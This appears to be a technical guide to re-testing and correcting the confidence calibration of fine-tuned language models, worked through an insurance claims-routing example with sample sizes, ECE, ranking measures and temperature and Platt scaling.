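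Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 contains a similar disclaimer, which also covers the model's outputs. The licence requires anyone who distributes a model made from Llama 3.1 to begin the new model's name with "Llama". This helps a deployer recognise the model family but not the checkpoint. Under either licence, a fine-tuner has no warranty from the base developer to rely on if a published calibration figure doesn't hold for the changed model.

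Hosts' guidance is not a contract, but it strongly suggests that they, too, expect customers to do the testing. In *AI on Azure*, Microsoft warns that the result of fine-tuning "is not guaranteed to improve" and advises customers to compare it with a baseline on examples kept out of training. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101* adds that customers must measure improvements instead of assuming them. Microsoft makes customers who run models on Azure's machine learning endpoints responsible for the models' behaviour, the test data and the standard for accepting a model. OpenAI, as described earlier, tells customers to run their own evaluations.

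The customer has some control over the tuned model. On Azure's serverless service, Microsoft reserves the tuned version for the customer, who can delete it at any time but can't download it. An outside auditor would therefore have to test it through the customer's account. A deployer that buys from a vendor has even less control and would have to negotiate for things such as notice of every model change, the name of the parent checkpoint and a confidence value for each answer.

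### When the responsible party lacks the evidence

The deployer may have a legal duty without the means to show that it has met it. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, written for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation is responsible for an automated decision, but that this organisation often doesn't hold the evidence it needs to explain the decision. The model's developer, the cloud provider, the software vendor and the company that uses the system may each have part of that evidence. Responsibility for fine-tuning and updates may not belong exclusively to any of them.

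Jankov and Piernot single out a gap in record-keeping that would also undermine a calibration test. Companies' software often logs what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the settings or the threshold. Suppose the insurance firm's vendor replaced the model halfway through the past six months. Staff mark 500 accepted answers from that period and find that 420 were right, or 84%, which is above an 80% threshold. But the old model got 225 of its 250 answers right (90%), while the new one got 195 of its 250 right (78%). The model the firm now runs is below the threshold, and the firm can't tell because its log doesn't show which version gave each answer.

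Some deployers don't have a list of the models they use, let alone the versions. *Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) cites a survey of 26 of the world's most important banks, fewer than half of which had a central inventory of their AI systems. It also points out that a customer can pin a hosted model's name in its software but can't stop the computation behind that name from changing. The log therefore needs a hosted model's version number, but the number doesn't guarantee that nothing has changed.

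A deployer with poor records can still check its gate. The insurance firm could have staff grade 200 answers that the product accepted this week, without seeing any confidence values or knowing which model produced the answers. If well below 80% were right, the firm would know that the gate was failing. It would need the confidence values to choose a new threshold, and the parent checkpoint to find out whether the vendor's fine-tuning was the cause.

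## How to run the re-test

In a re-test, the tester runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same cases and compares each model's confidence with its accuracy. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the effort goes into working out which answers are right.

Suppose the insurance firm also fine-tunes a model to sort each new claim into one of twelve categories, each with its own payment procedure. When the model's confidence is 90%, software starts that procedure without a human check. Other claims go to staff. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model only gives a confidence of 90%, 70% or 50%.

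### Fix the decision and the pass mark

The firm first writes down what it uses the confidence value for, which here is deciding whether a person checks the claim. At 90% confidence, the firm expects 100 errors per 1,000 accepted claims. It decides it can tolerate 130, so at least 87% of accepted claims must be right.

The firm should set this pass mark before anyone sees a result, because it is easy to justify accepting 84% afterwards. It should also decide what to do if the result is too uncertain to count as a pass or a fail, and the obvious option is to label more claims.

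### Use the product's own confidence signal

The tester records the same value that the software compares with the threshold, computed in the same way. Two values with the same name can differ a lot. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.45 to "motor theft", 0.05 to the other eleven categories together, and the remaining 0.50 to words such as "The" that could start a sentence. The raw probability of the chosen category is 0.45, but if the software considers only the twelve categories, it rises to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. The software would send the claim to staff if it used the first value and start a payment if it used the second.

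*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* compared these two calculations in 125 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Switching from one to the other changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with the rescaled ones.

A model may also fail to state its confidence in a readable form. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence number for fewer than 5% of its answers on three of the five question sets. A tester who drops the answers without a readable number measures calibration on an unusual subset. It is better to count those answers and treat them as the product does, for example by sending them to staff.

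### Draw cases from real use

The test cases should be a random sample of recent claims. The simplest way to keep them separate from the training data is to use only claims that arrived after the last training example. The firm should also remove follow-ups to older claims, and it shouldn't use the test claims to choose a checkpoint or a threshold.

The firm's existing records are a biased source of labels because staff checked only the claims that the gate sent to them, which are the ones that were hard for the model. Nobody checked the accepted claims, so the firm has to label a sample of those from scratch. The people who label them shouldn't see the model's answer or its confidence, since either could sway them.

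The tester should also record which claims are related, because the statistical analysis has to account for those relationships. A single storm may produce forty nearly identical claims, and correct answers to those are much weaker evidence than correct answers to forty unrelated claims.

### How many cases to label

The number of labels depends on how small a gap the firm wants to detect. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives this formula:

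$$N \ge \frac{\left(a\sqrt{e_0(1-e_0)} + b\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}\right)^2}{(e_1 - e_0)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled answers, $e_0$ is the error rate that the confidence implies, and $e_1$ is the error rate the tester wants to be able to detect. Setting $a = 1.96$ gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and setting $b = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if the true error rate is $e_1$ (80% power).

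To tell an accuracy of 85% from a stated 90%, the error rates are 0.10 and 0.15:

$$\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90} + 0.84\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 316$$

A correction on the same page raises this to 336. The number of labels needed rises sharply as the gap shrinks. Telling 80% from 90% takes 86 answers, but telling 88% from 90% takes about 1,860.

All of these answers have to come from the confidence band being tested. If only one claim in five gets a confidence of 90%, the firm needs 1,580 labelled claims to get 316 in that band. It can estimate the share without labelling anything by running the model on a few thousand claims. If the tuned model gives 90% confidence to 70% of claims and the original to 20%, labelling 1,000 claims puts 700 of the tuned model's answers and 200 of the original's in the band. With 200 answers, the firm could still reliably detect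 a fall in accuracy from 90% to about 83.5%.

Small tests also give unreliable results for medical models that predict patients' risks. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. Each test had 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 or 200 patients who have the predicted outcome and as many who don't, but the researchers calculated that a test of this model needs 949 patients. They advise testers to simulate results at the planned sample size before collecting data, and at the very least to get a precise estimate of calibration around the risk threshold where people act.

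### What the labels cost

Suppose an experienced claims handler needs six minutes to decide a claim's category and costs the firm $40 an hour. Labelling 1,000 claims takes 100 hours and costs $4,000. If a second person labels 200 of them independently to check consistency, the total is $4,800. The same labels can be used to test both models, because a claim's correct category doesn't depend on the model.

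A firm that only wants to know whether its gate works could label 316 accepted claims for about $1,300. It wouldn't learn whether the fine-tuning caused a shortfall, or how the model behaves at lower confidence.

Free text costs more to grade because each model writes its own answer. For the firm's other model, which answers customers' questions, 1,000 questions would produce 2,000 answers. Grading them at ten minutes each, with a second opinion on a fifth, would take 400 hours and cost $16,000. These hourly rates and times are assumptions, which a firm can replace with its own figures.

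### Run both models and plot the results

The tester runs the original and tuned models on the same claims, with the prompt and settings that the product uses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent, unless the lower temperature is the one under study, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the scores noisier.

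The firm's results might look like this:

| Confidence | Original: claims | Original: right | Tuned: claims | Tuned: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 176 (88%) | 700 | 560 (80%) |
| 70% | 400 | 292 (73%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| 50% | 400 | 192 (48%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 660 (66%) | 1,000 | 680 (68%) |

A reliability diagram plots these numbers, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above show underconfidence. The original model's points lie close to the line, while the tuned model's are all below it, with the largest gap at 50% confidence.

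The top row matters most to the firm. At 90% confidence, the tuned model is right 80% of the time, so it makes 200 errors per 1,000 accepted claims where the firm expected 100. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 77% to 83%, below the pass mark of 87%, so the tuned model fails the gate. The original model's interval runs from 83.5% to 92.5%, which is consistent with good calibration, but the firm would need more labels to show that the original passes.

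The tuned model also accepts many more claims. Unchecked wrong payments rise from 24 to 140 per 1,000 claims received.

Real confidence values vary continuously, so the tester has to choose the groups. One group boundary should be at the threshold, so that accepted and rejected answers never share a group.

### Ranking measures: AUROC and PRR

A gate needs confidence values that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

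Suppose a model gives four answers. The ones at 90% and 70% confidence are right, and the ones at 80% and 60% are wrong. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) starts from what a gate does. The tester rejects answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. *ReDAct* (2026), which describes a method for deciding when an AI agent should hand over a decision, gives the formula:

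$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each AUC is the area under a curve that plots average quality against the share of answers rejected. The three curves come from rejecting answers by confidence, at random, and in the best possible order.

For the four answers above, accuracy starts at 50%. Rejecting the least confident answer raises it to 67%, rejecting the next returns it to 50%, and rejecting a third raises it to 100%, because the one answer left is right. Random rejection would keep accuracy at 50% on average, so the gains over random are 0, 0.17, 0 and 0.50, which add up to 0.67. The best possible order would reject both wrong answers first, for gains of 0, 0.17, 0.50 and 0.50, or 1.17 in total. The PRR is 0.67 / 1.17, or about 0.57.

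The PRR depends on where the tester stops rejecting answers. *ReDAct* counts only the first 50% of rejections, as does *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), on the grounds that few users could practically reject more than half of a model's answers. With that limit, the PRR of the same four answers is 0.25. PRRs are therefore hard to compare unless testers state the limit they used.

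PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation or letter-writing, while AUROC needs every answer to be right or wrong. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses PRR as its main measure because it is less affected by the share of right answers in a dataset. Either measure would work for the claims model, since each category is right or wrong.

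Neither measure tests whether the confidence numbers are correct. If the model halved all four of its confidence values, the answers would stay in the same order, so AUROC and PRR wouldn't change. But an answer that used to get 90% confidence would now get 45%.

The claims model has a milder form of this problem:

| Measure | Original | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 68% |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.71 |
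| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| ECE | 0.024 | 0.140 |

After tuning, the model is slightly more accurate and ranks its answers slightly better. Its Brier score hardly changes, because the better ranking offsets the worse calibration. Only the ECE shows the worse calibration, and the firm still needs the accuracy of the accepted claims to work out how many errors will pass its gate.

### How much ECE comes from chance

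Chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated model some measured ECE, because lucky and unlucky groups don't cancel out. With $N$ answers in $M$ groups of equal size and an accuracy near $p$, the ECE from chance alone is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)M}{N}}$$

The 0.8 is the average size of a random deviation, measured in standard deviations. With ten groups and an accuracy near 80%, the chance ECE is about 0.07 for 200 answers and 0.02 for 2,000. So if a developer tests a perfectly calibrated model on 2,000 answers and a fine-tuner re-tests an equally well-calibrated version on 200, calibration error will seem to have tripled.

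Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating models whose true calibration they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Groups with equal numbers of answers gave less biased results than groups covering equal ranges of confidence. They recommend two estimators. One estimates the bias in each group and subtracts it, which worked better for well-calibrated models. The other uses as many equal-sized groups as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence from group to group, which worked better for poorly calibrated models.

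The bias also complicates comparisons, because the usual estimate can overstate the error by different amounts for different models, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes. Using this estimate to test for calibration rejects well-calibrated models too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

A tester can also estimate the chance ECE by simulation. A computer marks each test case "right" or "wrong" at random, using the model's confidence as the probability of "right", and then computes the ECE across all the cases. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of ECEs a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence values would get. For both versions of the claims model, the average simulated ECE would be just under 0.02. The original's measured ECE of 0.024 is well within the simulated range, and the tuned model's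 0.140 is far outside it.

### Test the difference between the models

The tuned model's ECE is 0.116 higher than the original's. A paired bootstrap shows how much that difference might vary with another sample of claims:

1. Draw 1,000 claims at random from the 1,000 test claims, putting each one back before the next draw. Some claims will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute both models' ECE on this new set and subtract one from the other.
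3. Repeat this 1,000 times and set aside the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences.

The range of the remaining differences is a 95% confidence interval. If the interval ran from 0.08 to 0.15, the firm could be confident that the tuned model was worse calibrated on its claims. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this method, with 1,000 repeats, to compare the ECE of answers in the assistant's and the user's messages. For the Brier score they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is possible because each answer has its own squared error.

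"Paired" means that each draw uses the same claims for both models. Some claims are hard for any model, and pairing prevents that shared difficulty from adding noise to the comparison. Miller gives the variance of an average difference between two models as

$$\frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores on each question. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of labels. (Miller's own worked example puts the saving at one third, but the formula gives one half.) A tuned model and its parent will often agree more closely than that.

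When claims are related, such as those from one storm, each draw should include or omit the whole group. In Miller's tests on a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. A tester who samples several answers to one question should also keep those answers together. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing models, can resample whole groups.

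If the interval includes zero, the firm still can't conclude that calibration is unchanged, because a small test can miss even a large change. To show that, it needs to choose in advance the largest change it would ignore, such as 0.03, and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits to look for changes between model versions. It also compares two samples from the same model, because a test that finds a difference there is faulty. The method comes from earlier work by Kaplan, who also checked that the test could detect a known change. A calibration tester could run this check by lowering every confidence value by ten points.

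### Check subgroups

An average can hide a group of customers for whom the gate works badly. Suppose the 700 accepted claims break down as follows:

| Type of claim | Accepted | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 400 | 348 | 87% |
| Home | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Travel | 100 | 62 | 62% |

Motor claims just reach the pass mark, while travel claims fall far short. The travel result is uncertain, but its whole interval, about 52% to 72%, is well below 87%. The firm could stop accepting travel claims automatically while it works out what to do about the rest.

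The firm should choose the subgroups before it looks at the results. If it tests ten independent subgroups at the 5% level and nothing is wrong with any of them, it still has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method, which *evalci* includes, corrects for this. Each subgroup's test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing is wrong. The tester sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest. To count as significant, the smallest has to be below 0.05 / 10, the next below 0.05 / 9, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

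An insurer can usefully group claims by policy type, by the customer's language, and by whether they resemble the training data. Small subgroups may need extra labels. If the firm deliberately labels more travel claims than a random sample would contain, it has to give each one less weight when computing the overall figures.

### Record the result

The record should let someone else repeat the test or recompute the figures. Its main part is a table with one row per claim, listing the model version, the answer, the confidence value, the correct category and the subgroup. The firm should keep this table for both models, since the host may later withdraw the original. The record should also include the full prompt, the settings, the labelling instructions, the dates of the claims and the pass mark.

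The summary should give the number of answers in each confidence band and an interval for every figure. If the claims come in groups, it should also give the number of groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, so a reader should ask how the tester computed the intervals.

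### How re-tests go wrong

**Leaked test cases.** If a claim was in the training data, the model may have memorised its category. A leak makes the model look more accurate than it is, which hides overconfidence. The usual sign is much higher accuracy on claims from before the training cutoff than on later ones. A tester can also leak information by fitting part of the method to the test set. *Confident in a Confidence Score* rescaled its scores to show users an estimated chance that an answer was right, setting the lowest score in the test set to 0% and the highest to 100%. The paper acknowledges that these limits should come from separate data. Even then, the top score would be 100% whether or not that answer was right.

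The test prompt may differ from the product's because the tester leaves out the company's instructions or uses the wrong chat template. To check, the tester can run some requests from the product's logs through the test software and compare the confidence values with the product's. They should match closely.

The prompt also has to suit the software that reads the answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested five models on multiple-choice science questions, and they averaged 80% with ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, measured accuracy fell to 14% because the grading software read only the first character of each reply. All five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which is a strong sign of a broken test. Software that looked for the final answer in the same replies measured 76% accuracy.

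Reusing a public benchmark avoids labeling costs, but the original model may have seen the answers in training, and the questions probably don't resemble insurance claims. The benchmark can reveal severe damage from fine-tuning, but not whether the firm's threshold works. If accuracy is much higher on the benchmark than on a small set of new claims, the firm shouldn't rely on the benchmark's calibration figures.

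Results can vary with the training seed, a number that determines the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. *Confident in a Confidence Score* trained each model with three seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B on translation, the PRR of average token probability rose by 0.092 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.107 across seeds. If the results follow a bell curve, PRR would fall in about one run in five.

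One seed is enough if the firm tests the exact model it will use. The firm can't assume the result holds for the next model trained on the same data, or for a different epoch of the same run. A firm that wants to know whether its training method is safe should train several models and test them on the same claims. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to more than two models.

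The replies that the firm's other model writes to customers are hard to grade, because two people may disagree about whether a reply is right. Grading by software is cheaper but can introduce its own errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested seven automatic graders and found that the length of an answer can bias both the grader and the confidence score. For example, long answers have low sequence probabilities, and a grader that counts matching words may also mark them down, which makes the confidence score look better at identifying wrong answers than it is. Language models used as graders were the least affected by length.

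A language model used as a grader makes mistakes. Suppose 90% of the replies are right, and the grader fails 8% of the right ones and passes 20% of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy will be about 85%, so a perfectly calibrated model will seem overconfident by about five points. People should therefore grade a random sample of the same replies, so that the firm can estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them.

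Confidence is also harder to define for free text. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sample several replies to each question, have a language model group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. This share tends to be too high because the same replies are used both to choose the answer and to measure its support. If a model is equally likely to reply "covered" or "not covered", the larger group in ten replies will contain 62% of them on average. Measuring the chosen answer's share in a second set of replies removes most of this inflation. But if the product's gate uses the inflated share, the tester has to check that share, using the same number of replies as the product does.

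### Judging someone else's re-test

A customer, auditor or regulator who receives a re-test report can check the following:

- **The model.** The report identifies the exact checkpoint, prompt and settings, and they match the product.
- **The confidence signal.** The tester measured the value that the product compares with its threshold, and counted any missing values.
- **The cases.** They come from real use, after the last training example, and include answers that the gate accepted.
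- **The number of labels.** With far fewer than 316 answers in the band around 90% confidence, the test could easily have missed a true accuracy of 85%.
- **The main result.** The report gives the accuracy of accepted answers, with an interval. An ECE or AUROC on its own doesn't show whether the gate works.
- **The original model.** The tester ran it on the same cases. Otherwise the report can't say what the fine-tuning changed.
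- **The grading.** The graders didn't see the confidence values, and the report says how often two graders agreed. If a language model did the grading, people checked a sample.
- **The pass mark.** A dated document shows that the tester set it before seeing the results.
- **The individual results.** The reviewer can get the table of cases and recompute at least the accuracy at the threshold.

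## How to correct a failed result and when to test again

The insurance firm's tuned claims model failed its test because its answers at 90% confidence were right only 80% of the time. The firm can adjust the confidence values, change how it trains the model, or stop using confidence to decide which claims staff check. Adjusting the values is the cheapest option, but it doesn't improve the answers. If the firm relabelled the top band as 80%, no claim would reach the 87% pass mark, and the software would send every claim to staff.

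### Temperature scaling

For each possible next token, a language model computes a raw score called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $p_i$ is its adjusted probability. A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The temperature setting that varies a model's wording uses the same formula, but this $T$ changes only the reported confidence.

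Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05. The difference between their logits is $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94. With $T = 2$ the difference falls to 1.47, and the confidence becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.47}} \approx 0.81$$

The option with the highest logit stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

To find $T$, the tester:

1. Sets aside labelled cases that the model did not train on, and splits them in two.
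2. Runs the model on one half and records the logits of all the possible answers.
3. Chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the adjusted probability of the correct answer.
4. Applies that $T$ to the other half and measures calibration there.

A tester who has probabilities but no logits can raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to add up to 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* shows that this gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$, so an API that returns the probabilities of all twelve claim categories is enough. The paper also warns against fitting $T$ on a sample in which the model made no mistakes, because the lowest penalty then comes from pushing every confidence to 100%, which would make an overconfident model worse. One safeguard is to require $T$ to be at least 1.

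Fitting a correction takes few labels. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), about 50 labelled examples were enough to greatly improve the calibration of Llama 3.1 8B's confidence in its answers to mathematics problems. Easier problems needed more, because a small sample of mostly right answers contains few of the errors that reveal overconfidence. Showing that the corrected model works still takes the hundreds of cases described earlier.

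### What a temperature cannot fix

Temperature scaling does little for a gate whose confidence values rank answers badly. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves this for any correction that maps a single confidence value to a new one and keeps the values in the same order. Every group of answers that the gate could accept after the correction is a group it could have accepted before, with a different threshold. (With more than two options, temperature scaling can reorder answers a little, because the adjusted confidence also depends on how the model spread the rest of its probability.)

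It also applies the same correction to every subgroup. At 90% confidence, the firm's tuned model was right on 87% of motor claims and 62% of travel claims. A correction that turned 90% into 80% would make the model underconfident by 7 points on motor claims and leave it overconfident by 18 on travel claims. The firm could fit a separate correction for each type of claim, but it would need labels for each type.

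A temperature that improves calibration on one kind of question can worsen it on another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. When they fitted $T$ on similar questions, a Llama 3.1 model had an ECE of 0.022. When they transferred a $T$ fitted on general instructions, temperature scaling raised that model's ECE from 0.178 to 0.251. It also worsened calibration for one of the other three models and improved it for the remaining two.

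Stated confidence has no logits. A tester can convert a stated confidence $c$ into a similar quantity, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and divide that by $T$, but no temperature can then move a value from above 50% to below it. This limits the correction for weak models that always state high confidence. Gemma 3 1B answered about a quarter of Shen's science questions correctly, and the best temperature only reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262.

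### Label smoothing during tuning

A fine-tuner who controls the training code can try to prevent overconfidence instead of correcting it afterwards. Label smoothing lowers the target that ordinary SFT sets, which is a probability of 100% for each desired token. With a smoothing rate $\beta$ and a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, the target is

$$(1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

for the desired token and $\beta/K$ for every other token. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the target for the desired token is just over 90%, and training penalises the model for going higher.

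Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned three pre-trained models on three public instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at $\beta = 0.1$. They tested each tuned model on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the MMLU results.

| Tuning data | Model | ECE, ordinary SFT | ECE, smoothed | Accuracy, ordinary SFT | Accuracy, smoothed |
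|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 0.134 | 0.094 | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.073 | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.125 | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 0.071 | 0.014 | 60.2% | 60.2% |
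| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 0.038 | 0.016 | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 0.353 | 0.016 | 54.1% | 54.2% |

ECE fell in all 27 comparisons across the three benchmarks, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 points. (One pair of results is doubtful. The paper lists identical figures for Mistral and Gemma on one benchmark after Alpaca training, which looks like a copying error.)

Smoothing did less for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 than for the 8-billion-parameter version. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become overconfident, so smoothing has nothing to correct. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this account well, since it has an even larger vocabulary and was the most overconfident model in the table. Huang and colleagues attribute the exception to a cap on Gemma's logits, although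 a cap would normally make extreme confidence harder to reach.

Jin and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they tried label smoothing on models that had already been through preference training. On familiar multiple-choice questions, it left Mistral 7B with an ECE of 0.190, compared with 0.056 for temperature scaling. When they trained on one set of trivia questions and tested free-text answers to another, the calibration error was between 0.30 and 1.00, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for the untreated models. They were comparing smoothing with their own method, and a failure this severe may be partly due to their training setup. Even so, the results show that a smoothed model can't be assumed to be calibrated without a test.

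Further training can also repair a model's calibration after fine-tuning, as Xiao et al. and Xie et al. showed on questions with checkable answers. Like label smoothing, it produces a new checkpoint that somebody has to test.

### Using the pre-trained model as a reference

Many pre-trained models are better calibrated than the models later trained from them, which suggests a way to fit a temperature $T$ without labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, run both models on the same unlabelled questions and keep the questions that both models answer the same way. They then choose the $T$ that brings the later model's probabilities closest to the pre-trained model's.

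Luo and colleagues leave out questions on which the pre-trained and tuned models disagree, because the pre-trained model's confidence describes its own answer. Suppose the pre-trained model gives option A 60% and option B 15%, while the tuned model has learned that B is correct. Matching their confidence would push the tuned model's confidence in B towards 15%, however often such answers are right. Luo and colleagues found that including these questions made $T$ too high and the tuned model underconfident.

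For Gemma 3 12B, their method reduced the average ECE across the 57 MMLU subjects from 0.237 to 0.086. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced it to 0.097, but had only a small labelled set for each subject. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compared the two methods again on MMLU. They were about equally good for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.034 without labels and 0.037 with them. For Qwen3 8B, the method with labels did better, at 0.049 compared with 0.081 without them.

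The method needs a pre-trained checkpoint and its token probabilities. The chat model a fine-tuner started from is a poor substitute because it may already be overconfident. OpenAI doesn't release the pre-trained version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used pre-trained models from other families. With Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. This is useful for API customers, but they still need the token probabilities of the model they are correcting.

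The reference model must also have learned something about the task. A pre-trained model has not been trained on the insurance firm's twelve claim categories, so its confidence in them may mean little. A similar problem arises with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. *BaseCal* (2026) had pre-trained models score free-text trivia answers written by their post-trained versions, and found the pre-trained models better calibrated in three families. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tried this with five Qwen3 reasoning models, and the pre-trained model gave a right final answer a higher probability than a wrong one only 46% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

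Zollo and colleagues instead generate two answers to each unlabelled question, record whether the answers match, and fit a correction that turns an existing score into the expected rate of agreement. The finished product then needs to generate only one answer per question. The method improved calibration across nine reasoning models, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes both times.

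Methods without labels can therefore supply a correction, but they can't show that the correction worked.

### Mapping stated confidence to measured accuracy

A customer who sees only the model's text output can still collect its stated confidence and have people mark the answers right or wrong. The simplest correction is a lookup table. If answers at a stated 95% are right 78% of the time, the software replaces 95% with 78%. Each row needs enough answers to give a stable figure, so fitting a smooth curve works better with small samples.

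Platt scaling fits a curve with two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\,+\,b)}}$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $\hat{c}$ the corrected one. The number $b$ shifts every value up or down, which a temperature can't do. For the tuned claims model, $a = 1.2$ and $b = -1.2$ would turn stated confidences of 90%, 70% and 50% into about 81%, 45% and 23%. The measured accuracies were 80%, 50% and 20%. In Shen's tests, Platt scaling cut Gemma 3 1B's ECE on science questions to 0.030, while the best temperature left it at 0.262.

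Isotonic regression can fit any staircase that never goes down as stated confidence rises, but it merges neighbouring values. In Shen's experiments it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, which leaves fewer places to set a threshold. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also warns that isotonic regression and lookup tables tend to overfit small samples. For example, in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a lookup table raised the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence on MMLU from 0.176 to 0.232, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.026. Platt scaling is the safer default for a customer with a few hundred labels.

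To improve the ranking, a customer needs extra information. *Pinocchio* (2026), for instance, includes a version that combines stated confidence with response length. Pasting the answer into a user message before asking about it may also give a better starting value.

### When to stop using confidence

In Shen's study, corrected confidence values were often still unfit for a gate. The study covers eleven open models of up to 14 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, for a total of 22 model-task pairs. Platt scaling improved ECE in nearly every pair, but a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 47% to 66% of the time.

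Shen then asked whether 200 labelled questions could justify a threshold. For each possible threshold, the procedure counts the errors among accepted answers and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence and adjusted for trying several thresholds. It approves a threshold only if that limit is no higher than the permitted error rate. It approved a threshold for 3 of the 22 pairs when the permitted rate was 20%, and for none when it was 10%.

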